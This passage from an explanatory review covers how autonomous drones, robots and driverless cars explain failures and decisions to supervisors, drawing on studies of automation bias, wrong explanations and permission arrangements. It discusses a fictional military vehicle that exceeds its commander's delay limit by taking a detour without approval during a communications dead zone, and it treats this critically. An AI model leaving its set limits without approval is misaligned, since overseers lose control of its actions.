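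Explanations appeared to help most when the robot couldn't reach the right shelf. Khanna and colleagues think people understood that it couldn't place the object, but then put it on a different shelf. The longest message also asked people to use the shelf location that was out of the robot's reach, while the shortest asked only "Place it for me". This more precise request may have mattered more than the explanation. Similarly, for a drone with a loose plug, "please push the battery connector in until it clicks" could be more useful than an account of the flight.

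After the first round, success differed significantly, but satisfaction with the explanations did not. A company that chose its wording by asking people which message they liked could have missed the difference in success. Confidence can also mislead, as it did for participants in Robb and colleagues' study who read history without context.

People may need less explanation when a failure repeats. One group heard the full version in the first round and only the shortest version afterwards. They solved 36% of the placing failures in the third round and 64% in the fourth, compared with 18% in both rounds for people who had heard only the shortest version. The difference in the third round was not significant, with 11 people in each group. Still, a fleet could try sending a full account the first time a fault occurs and a short one when it recurs, as long as the cause is the same.

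### Overriding a decision or leaving it alone

A supervisor who watches one drone constantly can't do much else, so a useful report may be one that lets the supervisor look away. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) measured neglect tolerance, or how far people will leave a robot alone while they do their own work. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a map. They pressed a button if the robot entered certain squares. Half had heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person watched three runs of about a minute each.

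In the first two runs, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost less often, and they were no slower to report the robot's errors. By the third run this advantage had disappeared, probably because everyone had learned what to expect. The change over time was significant (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for losses), but the differences within single runs were not. The maps also always came in the same order, so the third map itself could explain the result. The explanation made no clear difference to trust as measured by the questionnaires, which suggests that people's behavior can reveal effects that don't show up in their answers.

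The opposite risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's decision despite evidence against it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with five videos of simulated search missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five videos, and 78 people recruited online watched one each. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and started to track it. Five of the seven experts accepted the drone's decision. The online participants answered 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a drone correctly detected mist.

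Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's result shows that an explanation doesn't reliably lead people, even experienced ones, to catch a drone's mistake. They also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't establish that, because every video included some explanation. The video with the false person may also have been harder to judge, since ten of the online participants' comments on it were about trouble recognising objects.

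When two drones acted at once, 64% of the online participants understood both events with brief explanations and 48% with detailed ones. With about 16 people per video, that is a difference of two or three people. A direct request for manual control seems to have worked better. In another video, a drone's return command failed, and a blinking icon appeared with a message that the drone needed manual control to prevent a crash. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over.

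*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a better method than counting overrides, which doesn't show whether people override the right decisions. The researchers study drone operators who receive alerts about cyberattacks, and record each operator's judgement before and after the operator sees the AI's explanation. They then calculate how often operators who were wrong at first switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often those who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

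Suppose a supervisor initially disagrees with drone 14 about 30 decisions. The drone is right about 20 of them, and its reports change the supervisor's mind on 16 of those, for a score of 80%. The supervisor is right about the other ten but wrongly accepts the drone's decision on six, for a score of 40%. A report that only reassured the supervisor would raise the first score and lower the second.

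Researchers could score drone reports in this way if they knew the right choice in each case. The task in *Give Me a Choice* (2024) would suit such a test. Participants watch a simulated drone get into trouble, such as by flying towards trees, and hear an alarm ten seconds before they must choose an action. They then learn whether their choice saved the drone.

Real deliveries have provided little evidence so far. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) compared levels of autonomy on test flights between medical sites in upstate New York. Two pilots made 16 flights with the drone in sight and three more autonomous flights with it out of sight. Observers rated the pilots' situation awareness as highly effective on all three of these longer flights, slightly above the average for the other 16. The study was too small to show whether autonomy made a difference,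 and it did not test reports or overrides.

### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation may lead someone to take over from a vehicle that is behaving correctly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short simulated videos of a driverless car that always drove properly. Each participant saw nine scenes with three explanations: one that was accurate, one that gave the right action but the wrong reason, and one that got both wrong. For example, a car braking for a pedestrian might say that it was braking for a cyclist, or that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

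| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

After the researchers accounted for differences between people and scenes, an explanation with a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and one with both a wrong action and a wrong reason lowered it by 2.29. When the announced action was wrong, confidence was a further 0.45 points lower if that action would have caused an accident.

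People marked down the driving even though it was identical in all three versions, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The passengers' reaction may be sensible, because a car that announces a merge while it brakes has a fault, and a passenger can't tell whether it affects only the announcements. The experiment probably overstates how often people would notice such a mismatch, because each participant saw the same scene three times and could compare the explanations.

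The 39 participants in *A Transparency Paradox?* heard explanations during three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the explanations used terms too vague to reveal any errors, such as "vehicle" for a cyclist. On the other two, the explanations were specific and exposed one error in 22 messages on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

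| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 1 error | Specific, 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Twelve errors instead of one raised anxiety by 1.14 points, a large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The ride with twelve errors also increased the wish to take control by 1.08 points, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations, compared with the vague ride. That wish did not differ significantly between the two specific rides.

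The ride with one error scored almost the same as the vague one, so detail alone did not make people anxious. A vehicle's reports should therefore be as specific as its sensors allow. If a car detects someone in the road but often confuses cyclists with pedestrians, "stopping for someone in the road" is accurate and specific enough for a passenger.

People in both studies said whether they would like to take control but could not take it, so the results don't show how often a wrong explanation would lead to a harmful override.

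### A detour that exceeds the commander's limit

Sometimes the vehicle's information is correct and the person needs to change the limits of its mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional military scenario in which a driverless ground vehicle is taking an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander has chosen a partly covered route, told the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and asked it to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

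The vehicle first slows down because it is raising too much dust. Slowing down adds only 2–3%, so the vehicle acts on its own and sends the commander a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The vehicle reports that it needs a detour, which adds 7% and increases the risk of a breakdown, and that the casualty is stable. The message doesn't get through. The vehicle sends a second message saying it is in a communications dead zone and is taking the detour immediately. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway through the detour, and approves it.

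The first message has much of what a commander needs to relax a limit: the size of the excess, the reason for it and the main risk. But it doesn't say whether the 7% includes the time already lost to dust. On a 60-minute trip, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour takes about 4. If the dust has already cost 1.5 minutes, the total is 5.5, nearly twice what the commander allowed. The message also lacks an alternative and a deadline. A fuller one might read:

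> A fallen tree is blocking the route. The covered detour adds 4 minutes, bringing the total delay to 5.5 minutes, which exceeds your limit of 3. It also raises the risk of a breakdown. An open track would add only 1 minute but would expose the vehicle to drones. The casualty is stable. The vehicle will take the covered detour at 14:10 unless you choose otherwise.

The commander's late approval changes little because turning back halfway would waste more time than continuing. The log should therefore record that the vehicle left the route without approval and that the commander confirmed the decision later. The original order was also incomplete because it required the vehicle to send a recommendation but didn't specify whether to wait for an answer or what to do if none could arrive.

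A vehicle may also be unsure what its users want. The robot arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) learns a task from people's demonstrations. In one version of the experiment, it only asks for more demonstrations, while in another it first names the feature of the task it is uncertain about, so that people know what to demonstrate. The researchers made sure it always named the right feature, so the experiment tests how useful a correct explanation is, not what happens when the robot misjudges its own uncertainty. The pharmacy's drone could do something similar by asking "Is this medicine still useful at 12:20?" instead of "What should I do?"

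### Asking first, acting unless stopped, or acting and then reporting

The vehicle in the scenario first asked and then acted. Designers can choose between three arrangements, which differ mainly in how long the vehicle waits for a reply and how it treats a lack of one.

| Arrangement | Delay | If nobody answers | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask permission | Until a reply arrives | The vehicle waits or keeps to its old plan | The action is hard to undo and waiting is safe |
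| Act unless stopped | A fixed period, stated in the message | The vehicle acts when the period ends | There is a sensible default and some time to spare |
| Act, then report | None | The action stands | Waiting is dangerous, or the action is within agreed limits |

Asking permission can be dangerous for a drone, because hovering while it waits drains its battery. The 11:37 message avoids this by setting a time when the drone will turn back. Landing at Mill Lane still requires permission, because someone might be standing on the pad.

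When the link is poor, a vehicle that acts unless stopped may treat silence as consent even though the supervisor never received its message. It should therefore ask the supervisor's computer to confirm delivery. Without confirmation it may still have to act, but its next report should read "No contact", not "No objection".

Acting first, as the robot in *REX* did, is fastest but leaves the person with the least influence. If an action can be undone, the report should include instructions for undoing it and the deadline.

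Whether to wait for permission depends partly on how good people are at spotting a bad decision. Let $q$ be the chance that the vehicle's decision is wrong, $c$ the chance that the person would notice and correct it, and $W$ the time that a wrong decision would waste. If the person never rejects a sound decision, waiting saves time on average as long as the delay is less than

$$q \times c \times W.$$

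Suppose one decision in ten is wrong and each wrong decision wastes an hour. If people catch two mistakes in seven, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experts did with the false person, it is worth waiting at most 1.7 minutes per decision for their review. If better evidence in the report let them catch 80%, it would be worth waiting up to 4.8 minutes. Requiring permission achieves little if people approve almost everything, so it makes sense to improve the evidence before adding another approval button.

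### Correcting what the vehicle believes

If a drone won't land because its software wrongly records a van on the pad, the supervisor needs a way to correct the error. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm whose users can make such corrections. If the robot reports that it can't do something because the microwave is closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!" The software then changes the stored state, and the robot offers the action again.

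When the robot hasn't found an object, the software first suggests moving the wheelchair to get a better view. These suggestions were correct 78% of the time in tests. If moving doesn't help, the software adds the object based on what the user says. The software also explains errors in the robot's stored state, but unusual labels made these explanations less accurate. For example, the robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary that translates such names raised the explanations' accuracy from 79% to 92%. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find the system helpful.

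*Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) describes a way to correct beliefs that a robot has inferred. The software shows non-experts each fact behind an inference, and they choose the most correct version of that fact. A supervisor could use a similar screen to correct "The pad is occupied" without understanding the rest of the drone's reasoning.

The people correcting a vehicle can also be wrong. A supervisor who phoned Mill Lane ten minutes ago may tell the drone that the pad is free just as a van is parking on it. The drone should store the statement with its source and time, and look at the pad again before landing. If its camera still shows a van, it should send the supervisor the picture and ask again.

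### How a person can check the report

A supervisor can do this kind of checking only if the report includes something to check. The table gives examples for a delivery drone.

| Claim | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a headwind of 20 km/h" | Compare airspeed with ground speed | A faulty airspeed sensor, unless a nearby weather station confirms the wind |
| "The battery is at 30%" | Estimate the energy used since take-off | A battery that held less than expected at take-off |
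| "A crane is blocking the route" | Look at a picture with the time on it | Anything outside the frame |
| "The pad is occupied" | Look through the depot's own camera | A van that leaves or arrives a minute later |

The battery check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a drone with a 600 Wh battery has flown for 11 minutes at about 1,000 watts. It should have used about 183 Wh, which leaves 417 Wh, or 70%, if the battery was full at take-off. If the gauge shows 30%, the drone would have had to use 420 Wh, an average of nearly 2,300 watts. Unless something has more than doubled its power use, the gauge is probably wrong or the battery was not full at take-off. Measuring the battery's voltage with a separate sensor could help show which.

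A second reading is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. Two battery displays that use the same faulty gauge will show the same error. A person can interpret a picture without relying on the software that labelled it, but the picture comes from the same camera the software used, so it can't reveal anything the camera didn't capture.

People also need time to check the video. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's online participants checked its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at the same time, whether true or false, only about 20% looked at both videos. The detailed explanation included the relevant frames so that people wouldn't have to search for them, and some participants used those pictures instead of the live video.

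However, their interface showed the detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. In one video, a drone mistakenly detected mist with high confidence, so the interface left the details out of an incorrect report. It would be safer for every report that requires a decision to include a small picture that the supervisor can enlarge, regardless of the drone's confidence.
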